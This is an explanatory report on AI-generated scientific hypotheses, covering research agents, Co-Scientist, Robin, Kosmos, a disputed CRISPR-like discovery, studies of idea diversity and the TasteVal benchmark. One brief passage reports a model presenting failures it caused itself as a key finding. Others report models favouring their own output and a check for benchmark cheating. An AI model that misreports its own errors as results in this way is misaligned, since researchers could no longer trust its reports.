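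Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team also say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30 percent, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors, and the agents solved all but one of those problems themselves.

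Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and most of the AI reviews were negative too. The team's views could have had more influence on its explanation of what went wrong, which it based on the agents' logs. Team members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on early conclusions.

The set-up may also have made the agents look worse. They had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative result. A software bug also forced that agent to restart 14 times, and it lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the personality agent restarted only five times and failed in similar ways. Their rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol on different software is a better check.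 The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

### Newer models on Epoch's tasks

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since those runs. Epoch AI has tested some of them on its own staff's work, and the results look similar. In the October 2026 round, Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

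In November, Hong reported that models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias may ignore a useful human hypothesis even when given one.

These results may not hold for long. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65 percent on Epoch's tasks in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November, a large gain if the two rounds are comparable. But the tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the average could rise without any improvement in research ideas.

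*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026) took 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks and gave AI systems research context comparable to what the human authors had. Across 456 research runs, the systems frequently failed to arrive at the key decisions those authors had made.

If AI rarely arrives at the decisions behind successful human papers, people may be contributing something that it would otherwise miss. AI's decisions aren't necessarily worse, though, since most questions have more than one good approach. The comparison probably exaggerates the human contribution, because ICLR selects only a small share of papers for talks, and most human researchers wouldn't have arrived at those decisions either.

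## AI hypotheses in biology

AI hypotheses in biology go back at least to Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues put into service at the end of 2005. Adam was used to find the genes that encode certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, in baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained these enzymes but not which genes encoded them.

Adam worked from a logical model of yeast's chemistry and a database of known genes and enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains that Adam used standard software to look for yeast genes similar to genes known to encode a given enzyme. Each match gave a hypothesis that the yeast gene encoded the same enzyme. Adam tested these hypotheses by growing yeast. If a gene encodes an enzyme that yeast needs to make an amino acid, a strain without the gene should grow poorly unless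 its food contains the amino acid.

Adam chose experiments that would keep down the total cost of finding all the genes. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, people only had to maintain the equipment and restock supplies while the machine ran. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 experiments a day. In 2009 King and colleagues announced that they had confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

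People chose the question and also fixed the form of the answer, since Adam's hypotheses were all about which gene encodes which enzyme. Systems built on language models don't have this restriction and can propose an explanation of almost anything people have written about.

### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that runs on Google's Gemini models. A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints, and can add comments or hypotheses while the system runs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of agent, with a supervisor that divides the computing time among them.

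The Generation agent searches the literature and produces hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. The Reflection agent reviews them. Giving this second agent web search stopped the system from producing implausible hypotheses that only looked new.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs, simulates a debate about which is better and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the loser had the higher rating. Meanwhile, the Proximity agent works out which hypotheses are similar. The Evolution agent revises promising hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament. Finally, the Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them to the other agents.

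Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a Co-Scientist run had higher Elo ratings than early ones. These ratings are weak evidence of quality because Co-Scientist assigns them itself. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank was 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected if all four systems were equally good.

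One Co-Scientist comparison comes close to testing whether human and AI hypotheses complement each other. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's own hypotheses eventually outscored the experts' guesses. However, when Co-Scientist improved an expert's guess, the result eventually outscored the hypotheses it had developed alone. So a human idea that was worse than the AI's may still have led to a better final hypothesis.

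Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The ratings again came from Co-Scientist, nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory, and the comparison doesn't account for the time the experts spent. A guess from a different AI model might have helped just as much.

### Leukaemia and liver experiments

For the first laboratory test, people gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might have a new use against any of 34 types of cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. All three already had some evidence supporting them, and one, binimetinib, had done little on its own in an earlier trial with patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment.

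In a harder test, Co-Scientist then had to propose, without expert feedback, treatments that had no earlier laboratory evidence for this use. Experts chose three of its candidates to test, and one, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, it took effect at an eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times the concentration that the non-leukaemia cells did, so KIRA6 might suit only some forms of the disease.

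Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver scarring. Experts selected its three top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells (organoids).

One success in three would be impressive for new cancer treatments if it held up in patients, but most drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. The leukaemia tests also didn't compare the system's candidates with drugs the oncologists had thought of themselves. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that such results support only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that did well in the dish.

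### The bacterial gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages have a capsid, a shell that holds their DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs can make their own capsids and spread from one bacterium to another, sometimes carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. They turn up in many species of bacteria, which was a puzzle because a given phage can usually infect only a narrow range.

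A group at Imperial College London had worked out how cf-PICIs came to exist in so many species but hadn't yet published the answer. The researchers gave Co-Scientist minimal background and asked it the same question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. The group had found the same thing in its own experiments.

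Much of the answer was already in print, though. A 2023 paper by José Penadés, one of the Imperial researchers, and others showed that cf-PICIs build their own capsids and take only their tails from phages. Co-Scientist still had to propose that the tails could come from phages that infect different species. That was the important step, but it was much smaller than working out the whole mechanism.

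The researchers contributed the question and some background. They also knew that the question had an interesting answer, which scientists usually don't know when they choose a question. Kirgis and colleagues later used unpublished work in the same way to test agents on AI research, and the agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable. The Co-Scientist test covered only one question, so it can't show how often Co-Scientist would be right. It also took the laboratory's experiments to show that the hypothesis was correct.

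### Robin and Kosmos

*Robin* (2025) presents a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that proposes hypotheses and analyses experimental results. People asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested using drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People ran the laboratory tests, Robin analysed the data, and the results informed the next round of candidates. Ripasudil had the strongest effect of the drugs tested.

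Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease and for similar conditions. Robin's contribution was to propose them for the dry form, because of their effect on clearing debris. Its data analysis also relied heavily on instructions that experts in the field had written and refined.

In 2026 Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman notes that both systems did in hours what usually takes a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. The cell experiments still took the usual amount of time.

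Kosmos, a later system by some of Robin's developers, starts with a dataset and a broad goal that people supply. It then alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) present seven discoveries from several fields. Three matched findings that human researchers had already made but Kosmos hadn't seen.

Independent scientists judged 79 percent of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate, but only about 58 percent of those that interpreted or combined results, which are the closest to hypotheses. The dataset is also a bigger human contribution than it may appear, because somebody had to decide what was worth measuring.

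### The CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that it said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), compares the discovery to CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of certain bacteria. CRISPR later became the basis of gene-editing medicines.

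Biologists search DNA databases with software that looks for predefined features. The software misses anything strange that nobody thought to specify, and experts can examine only a small part of the data themselves. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether AI agents could notice such oddities. They had the agents examine the DNA around the genes for reverse transcriptases, a widespread family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The database they searched held 1.9 billion protein clusters.

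About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates came from jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The gene for a reverse transcriptase was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

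The session logs show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. In Staphylococcus bacteria infected with such a phage, the repeats were highly active and appeared as separate units. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a set of different RNA molecules may direct the enzyme, but nobody knows what the system does.

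Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it for research. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

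Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the Copenhagen work can't have reached the agents through training or the biology team. But the reply doesn't address the explanation Mestre thought more likely. The logs show how Claude noticed the repeats, but to judge how far people guided the search, outsiders would also need to know what instructions the agents received and why the team chose this family of enzymes. When Hunt reported on the dispute on October 8, it was unresolved and the system's function was still unknown.

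Other biologists objected to the fuss over the finding. As MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out, the agents had found a new pattern around a known kind of enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

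If Anthropic's account is right, the agents noticed something they had no specific instructions to look for, much as Semmelweis noticed the meaning of his colleague's death. Semmelweis then formed a hypothesis about the cause and tested it, which nobody has yet done for this enzyme system. If the Copenhagen team found the same thing independently, its finding would have added little to what the agents found, and human and AI ideas would have overlapped in this case instead of complementing each other.

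### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

A computer can often check a mathematical proof quickly and cheaply, but Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Automation has not removed these limits. James Zou of Stanford told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

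*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

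The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the team hadn't examined the quality of the extra hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

The backlog also includes scientists' own ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a field often asked the AI what to investigate. Those working on a specific research question usually supplied their own question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. These findings describe current practice but don't show that the AI's ideas would be worse, because scientists may supply their own out of habit or enjoyment.

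A backlog changes what another hypothesis is worth. When a laboratory has tests to spare, a new hypothesis adds its full chance of being right. When the laboratory is already using all its tests, the new hypothesis has to replace another one:

> gain = chance that the new hypothesis is right − chance that the one it replaces is right

Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests a year and every correct hypothesis is equally valuable. A person proposes a hypothesis with a 30 percent chance of being right. If the laboratory has only nine others to test, the new one adds 0.3 expected discoveries. If it already has ten planned and the weakest has a 20 percent chance, the new one replaces that one and adds only 0.1. Once AI supplies ten hypotheses with a 30 percent chance each, the person's hypothesis adds nothing.

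An exceptional human hypothesis keeps much of its value. One with a 90 percent chance of being right would still add 0.6 expected discoveries in the last case. A less promising one can also be worth testing if it covers something that AI's hypotheses miss. About half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects, so the ideas AI misses may be the riskier ones.

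The calculation assumes that the laboratory knows which hypotheses are best. Suppose instead that it has 100 waiting, half with a 30 percent chance of success and half with a 10 percent chance, and can't tell which are which. Testing ten at random gives two expected discoveries. Adding a human hypothesis with a 30 percent chance raises that by only about 0.01, because the laboratory will probably never test it. Someone who could pick out ten of the better hypotheses would raise the expected number from two to three. In this example, choosing well among the existing hypotheses adds about a hundred times as many expected discoveries as contributing another good one.

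Experts did much of the choosing between hypotheses in the Co-Scientist experiments, but AI may take over that work too. Codreanu told Gamble that he was optimistic about AI helping to rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. The difficulty is weighing these criteria against each other, for instance when one hypothesis is cheap to test but would change little, and another would cost a year's budget and probably fail.

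## Thousands of scientists judge AI ideas, and how varied the ideas are

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge whether AI hypotheses on questions from the scientists' own papers were worth testing. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and emailed 112,101 authors. About 6 percent (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of those supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

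The team also measured how much the AI hypotheses resembled each other, which bears more directly on whether human ideas still add anything.

### The models and the ratings

OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the question, some background facts and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. One question was why groups whose members are liable for each other's debts repay loans more often than individual borrowers. The human hypothesis was that group members watch and pressure each other. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the question and background but not the human hypothesis, and discarded any question or background that came too close to revealing it.

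Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o. Five were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were research agents that also search the web. Nearly all date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Each author received five AI hypotheses, which the team picked to be as different as possible. Authors rated three qualities from 1 to 9: novelty (whether the hypothesis added anything new to the background), feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and probability (how likely it was to be true). They also rated adoption, or how likely they would be to study the hypothesis in a new paper.

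Average ratings were near the middle of the scales in all four fields. The authors didn't rate other people's hypotheses in the same way, so we can't tell whether a colleague's ideas would have scored higher. Nobody tested the hypotheses, and in the Stanford experiments the ratings of written proposals barely predicted how the projects turned out.

### Differences by field and seniority

Social scientists gave AI hypotheses lower marks for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in any other field did. Bao and colleagues suggest that social scientists often disagree about which theory applies, so there is no settled view for a model to learn and reproduce. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

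Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt AI hypotheses, about 8 percent more willing than social scientists after accounting for the quality ratings. The gap came from senior scientists, as among the least-cited, willingness didn't differ significantly between fields. Willingness fell with seniority in every field, but more than four times as steeply in social science as in any other.

Senior scientists were less willing to work on the hypotheses, possibly because they already had more ideas than they could test, but they didn't rate the hypotheses as worse. Low adoption is therefore poor evidence that an idea is bad.

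Of the three quality ratings, probability had the strongest link with adoption. A one-point higher probability rating was associated with a 0.31-point rise in adoption, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists who choose among AI's hypotheses this way will mostly test the safe ones.

### Scientists preferred ideas like their own

Bao and colleagues used embeddings to measure how much an AI hypothesis resembled the author's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

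AI hypotheses that were 0.1 closer to the author's own were rated about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Adoption was 0.13 points higher even after controlling for those three ratings. The adoption figure compares hypotheses rated by the same author, so it can't be due to some authors rating more generously than others.

Some of this preference is reasonable, because the authors had usually tested their own hypotheses already and may have had good evidence that a similar one was true. But it makes the ratings a biased measure of what AI could add. An AI hypothesis that repeats the author's is of little use to that author, yet it tends to get higher marks for probability and adoption. A correct explanation that never occurred to the author tends to get lower ones. The ratings therefore favor AI ideas that overlap with human ones, even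 though AI can complement scientists only where its ideas differ from theirs.

AI judges trained on such ratings could learn the same preference. Existing models' judgments agreed only weakly with the scientists' (a correlation of 0.35 at most). Bao and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. In biology, it was right 69 percent of the time on novelty and 67 percent on probability. However, the model's instructions included the scientist's own hypotheses, so it may have learned to use resemblance to those hypotheses as a shortcut.

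### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis proposes that no effect or relationship exists, for instance that peer pressure has nothing to do with why groups repay their loans. Such hypotheses can be useful, as when Semmelweis got closer to the cause of childbed fever partly by finding that the priest's route and the delivery position made no difference.

The human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues blame the training data. Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so models learn little about what didn't work.

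The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and null results are hard to publish. Models can write null hypotheses on request. To build the software that counted them, the team had o3-mini write 1,000, and two people who checked 100 of these agreed that all were null hypotheses. One extra line in the prompt might therefore have closed much of the gap.

Picking a null hypothesis worth testing is harder. It usually means finding an effect that everyone in the field expects but that doesn't exist. Scientists who remember their own failed experiments may know where to look. An AI could not learn this from published papers, but it could if laboratories recorded their failures and gave it access to the records.

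### Why variety matters

Suppose AI proposes ten hypotheses about a problem, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, and one correct hypothesis is enough to solve it. A person proposes an eleventh, which has only a 5 percent chance of being right, regardless of whether any of the AI's hypotheses are right.

If AI's ten hypotheses all rest on the same assumption, they may stand or fall together. AI alone then has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem, and the human hypothesis raises it to:

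> 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

If the ten are independent of each other, AI alone has a chance of 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65.1 percent. The human hypothesis now raises it to:

> 1 − (0.90¹⁰ × 0.95) = 66.9 percent

An eleventh hypothesis from AI, of the same kind as its first ten, makes a useful comparison:

| | AI's ten | Ten plus one more from AI | Ten plus one from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's hypotheses stand or fall together | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
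| AI's hypotheses are independent | 65.1% | 68.6% | 66.9% |

A human hypothesis that is half as likely to be right as each AI hypothesis is still worth more than another AI hypothesis if the AI hypotheses are all alike, but worth less if they are independent. Real sets of AI hypotheses fall somewhere between these two extremes.

The person's advantage also depends on AI being unable to vary its approach. If AI found a second assumption with an independent 10 percent chance of being right, the chance of solving the problem would rise from 10 to 19 percent, more than the person achieved.

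Variety matters here because one success is enough. If every correct hypothesis were valuable in its own right, ten hypotheses with a 10 percent chance each would yield one success on average, and the human hypothesis would add 0.05 to that average, whether or not the ten were linked.

Shared errors also limit what a field can learn from repeated tests. In a simulation by Bao and colleagues, studies that rely on AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* studies are worth only this many independent ones:

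> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, even a million studies are worth no more than five independent ones. But the team assumed the 0.2 for the simulation, and nobody has measured the real figure.

### How narrow the range of AI ideas is

In the survey, chat models often gave similar answers to the same question. Reasoning models differed more from each other, from the chat models and from the human authors. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models or people had more varied ideas. Their title's claim that AI lacks the imagination to diverge therefore fits the chat models much better than the reasoning models.

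Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, instead counted ideas by kind. For 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications, they worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired each one. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and proposed a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of reason for doing the research and seven kinds of method.

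The measure of variety was normalised entropy. If *p₁* to *p₇* are the shares of ideas in the seven categories, it is:

> −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇) / log₂ 7

This score equals 1 when all seven categories are equally common and 0 when every idea falls into a single category. A source with half its ideas in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other six would score 0.82. For the reasons behind the research, human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The gap was smaller for methods, with human ideas at 0.92 and the models' ideas between 0.72 and 0.88.

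Depending on the model, 47 to 64 percent of AI ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 percent of human ideas. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models and found that 34 percent of AI ideas mainly combined existing things, compared with 2 percent of human ideas. People were more likely than the models to propose replacing one part of an existing method, which they did in 9 percent of their ideas, compared with 1 percent for the models.

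The task itself probably encouraged the models to combine papers, since anyone given a handful of papers and told to find gaps across them is likely to do so. The models kept this preference with different prompts and longer summaries of the papers, but they always started from several papers. The human authors could also draw on failed attempts, colleagues and years of experience, so some of the difference between human and model ideas may reflect what the models had to work with.

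Tang and Yang used a similar set-up and found that AI ideas cluster more tightly than human papers. Their first version covered 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning, from four agent systems and six models. A later version covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, with each idea starting from a set of five papers. They used embeddings to measure how spread out the ideas were and how far they moved from the starting papers. Human papers that later cited the starting papers moved further from them than the AI ideas did. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas involved a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent used a new method.

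People writing later papers had newer research to build on, so they would have moved further. Agents that could search the literature also moved further than a model that could not, which suggests that limited reading explains part of the difference. But limited reading does not as easily explain the contrast between new methods and old questions, which fits the pattern in which people choose the question and AI looks for ways to answer it.

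Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) point out in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that embeddings can exaggerate how alike AI ideas are. Two people's suggestions to eat plenty of fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. AI proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71 because their descriptions used the same phrases. The categories Chen and colleagues used depend less on wording, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the narrow range they found.

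The worked example depends on whether AI's ideas succeed or fail together, which none of these studies measured. How similar two hypotheses look doesn't settle this, because different-looking hypotheses can depend on the same false assumption and similar ones can fail for unrelated reasons. To find out, researchers would have to test many AI hypotheses on each of many problems and count how often every hypothesis for a problem failed.

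### Can better prompts supply the variety?

Without special prompts, AI ideas are usually less varied than human ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports this for all five datasets it compares, though the AI ideas in them come from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4. But prompts can make a large difference to how varied AI ideas are.

Deng and colleagues had people and GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products. They then asked the model to answer as various ordinary people, such as a college student who loves Zumba. This made separate sessions differ more from each other, but the ideas within each session became more alike. To counter that, they had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different, and then develop the ideas. With both changes, the model's ideas were more varied than the human participants' ideas, by a measure based on meaning instead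 of embeddings. The team got the same result with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is good evidence that models can produce more varied ideas than they do by default. It is weaker evidence about science, because appealing to customers is enough for a fitness product, but a hypothesis has to be true. A model could easily make its hypotheses more varied by making them less plausible.

*On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* found no such drawback in more than 300,000 research ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Letting the models reason for longer increased the distance between ideas on the same topic by 13 to 36 percent. A prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability for each, produced a similar increase with little reasoning. AI judges' ratings of originality,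 feasibility and clarity did not change, but the scientists' survey showed that AI judges often disagree with experts.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect when they let two models reason for longer. The share of ideas about connecting separate lines of research rose from 50 to 71 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two studies used different models and different measures. An AI can increase the distance between its ideas by combining a wider range of subjects, yet still make the same kind of proposal every time. Longer reasoning may therefore help more with finding new subjects than with finding new kinds of proposal.

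Another approach is to vary what the model reads. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 machine learning ideas with ten models. When a model repeatedly worked from the same eight papers, its ideas were 6 to 18 percent less varied than with no papers. When the team pooled ideas from different sets of papers, variety was 10 to 18 percent higher for four of the five ways of choosing the papers. Average quality and novelty changed little.

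A human hypothesis might also give the AI a new starting point. That could explain why Co-Scientist's ratings were highest when it began with an expert's guess. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, software chose the papers, so AI can get new starting points without a person supplying an idea. *FlowPIE* (2026) describes a system that searches for new papers while it develops several separate groups of ideas. The system produced more varied ideas than earlier ones did.

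### Mixing models and training new ones

Models from different companies tend to propose similar ideas, so using several of them is not an easy way to get independent ones. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models from different providers converged on similar solutions, most of them digital. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed from the same papers had an average similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. The two models' ideas may score as more similar partly because the models share a writing style.

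Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies, so switching suppliers may add little variety. Combining different reasoning models looks more promising, since they differed from each other in the survey.

Wang and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 versions of four families of open models. Without papers to read, the newer versions produced somewhat more varied ideas on average, but an AI judge rated their quality about 0.34 points lower on a 10-point scale. Giving the newer models papers no longer increased variety on average, mainly because their ideas were already more varied without them. Qwen's ideas became more varied but Nemotron's became less varied, which suggests that variety doesn't automatically increase as companies release new models.

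## Choosing experiments in AI research: the TasteVal benchmark

A wide range of ideas is only useful if somebody tests the right ones. Research taste is judgment about which problems to take up, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into two parts. Strategic taste covers noticing anomalies worth investigating and choosing problems that matter. Tactical taste covers designing experiments that can distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting the results.

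Semmelweis needed strategic taste to ask why one maternity division was deadlier than the one next door, and to see that his colleague's death was a clue. He needed tactical taste to work out that changing the priest's route would test the theory that terror was causing the deaths. An AI could be better than people at tactical taste but worse at strategic taste. People might then still be useful for choosing problems after AI had taken over the experiments.

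### An early test based on citations

Strategic taste is hard to measure because nobody learns how the projects a researcher turned down would have gone. Mahajan and colleagues used citations as a substitute measure. They collected 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good answers, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A model then read short descriptions of the ideas, without the results, and chose which of two projects a researcher should pursue. The team turned many such choices into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking.

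Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did badly, even when prompted to predict citations. Longer summaries barely helped. Gemini did better (a correlation of 0.525) when given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that the models weren't superhuman. They didn't test any people, who might have done just as badly. Citation counts may also depend on how famous the authors are and how expensive the experiments were. Since all the papers had at least 20 citations, the test couldn't show whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail.

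### How a TasteVal run works

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, avoids these problems by leaving out strategic taste. It measures experimental taste, the part of research taste that remains once a researcher has a problem to work on. The model chooses real experiments and sees their results.

The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It reads the task, can search the web, and describes an experiment in words, but it cannot write or run the code. A second model, the Coder, runs the experiment and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill shouldn't affect the comparison. It is told not to interpret the results or suggest what to do next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed, and the Researcher has to submit a fuller description.

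The Researcher then reads the report and proposes another experiment. This continues until the Researcher has used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, or until 120 hours have passed. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that companies can't train models on them, but they published a separate example task. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts new text in each language, with all nine counting equally.

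The collection includes 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and which pages are spam. In the example, it begins by giving every language an equal share with no filtering. This probably won't score well, but it provides a baseline for measuring how much later changes help.

The Researcher sees its score on one dataset, while the final result comes from a separate test set whose scores it never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the runs for cheating, such as training on the data used for the visible score, and found none in the final submissions of the strongest models.

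Separating the Researcher from the code seems to have made little difference to the models' performance. Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as when it directed the Coder.

### The experts and the two multipliers

The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had research experience relevant to their task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject. The experts then directed the same Coder with the same time limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

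At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The benchmark compared each model's average over six runs per task with this baseline, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's performance. However, each task had only about three experts, and their results varied widely, so a larger group would probably have produced a stronger baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

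> compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. By this definition, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run as taking all 40 hours, and the stronger run as taking the time it needed to first reach that score. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert would have needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

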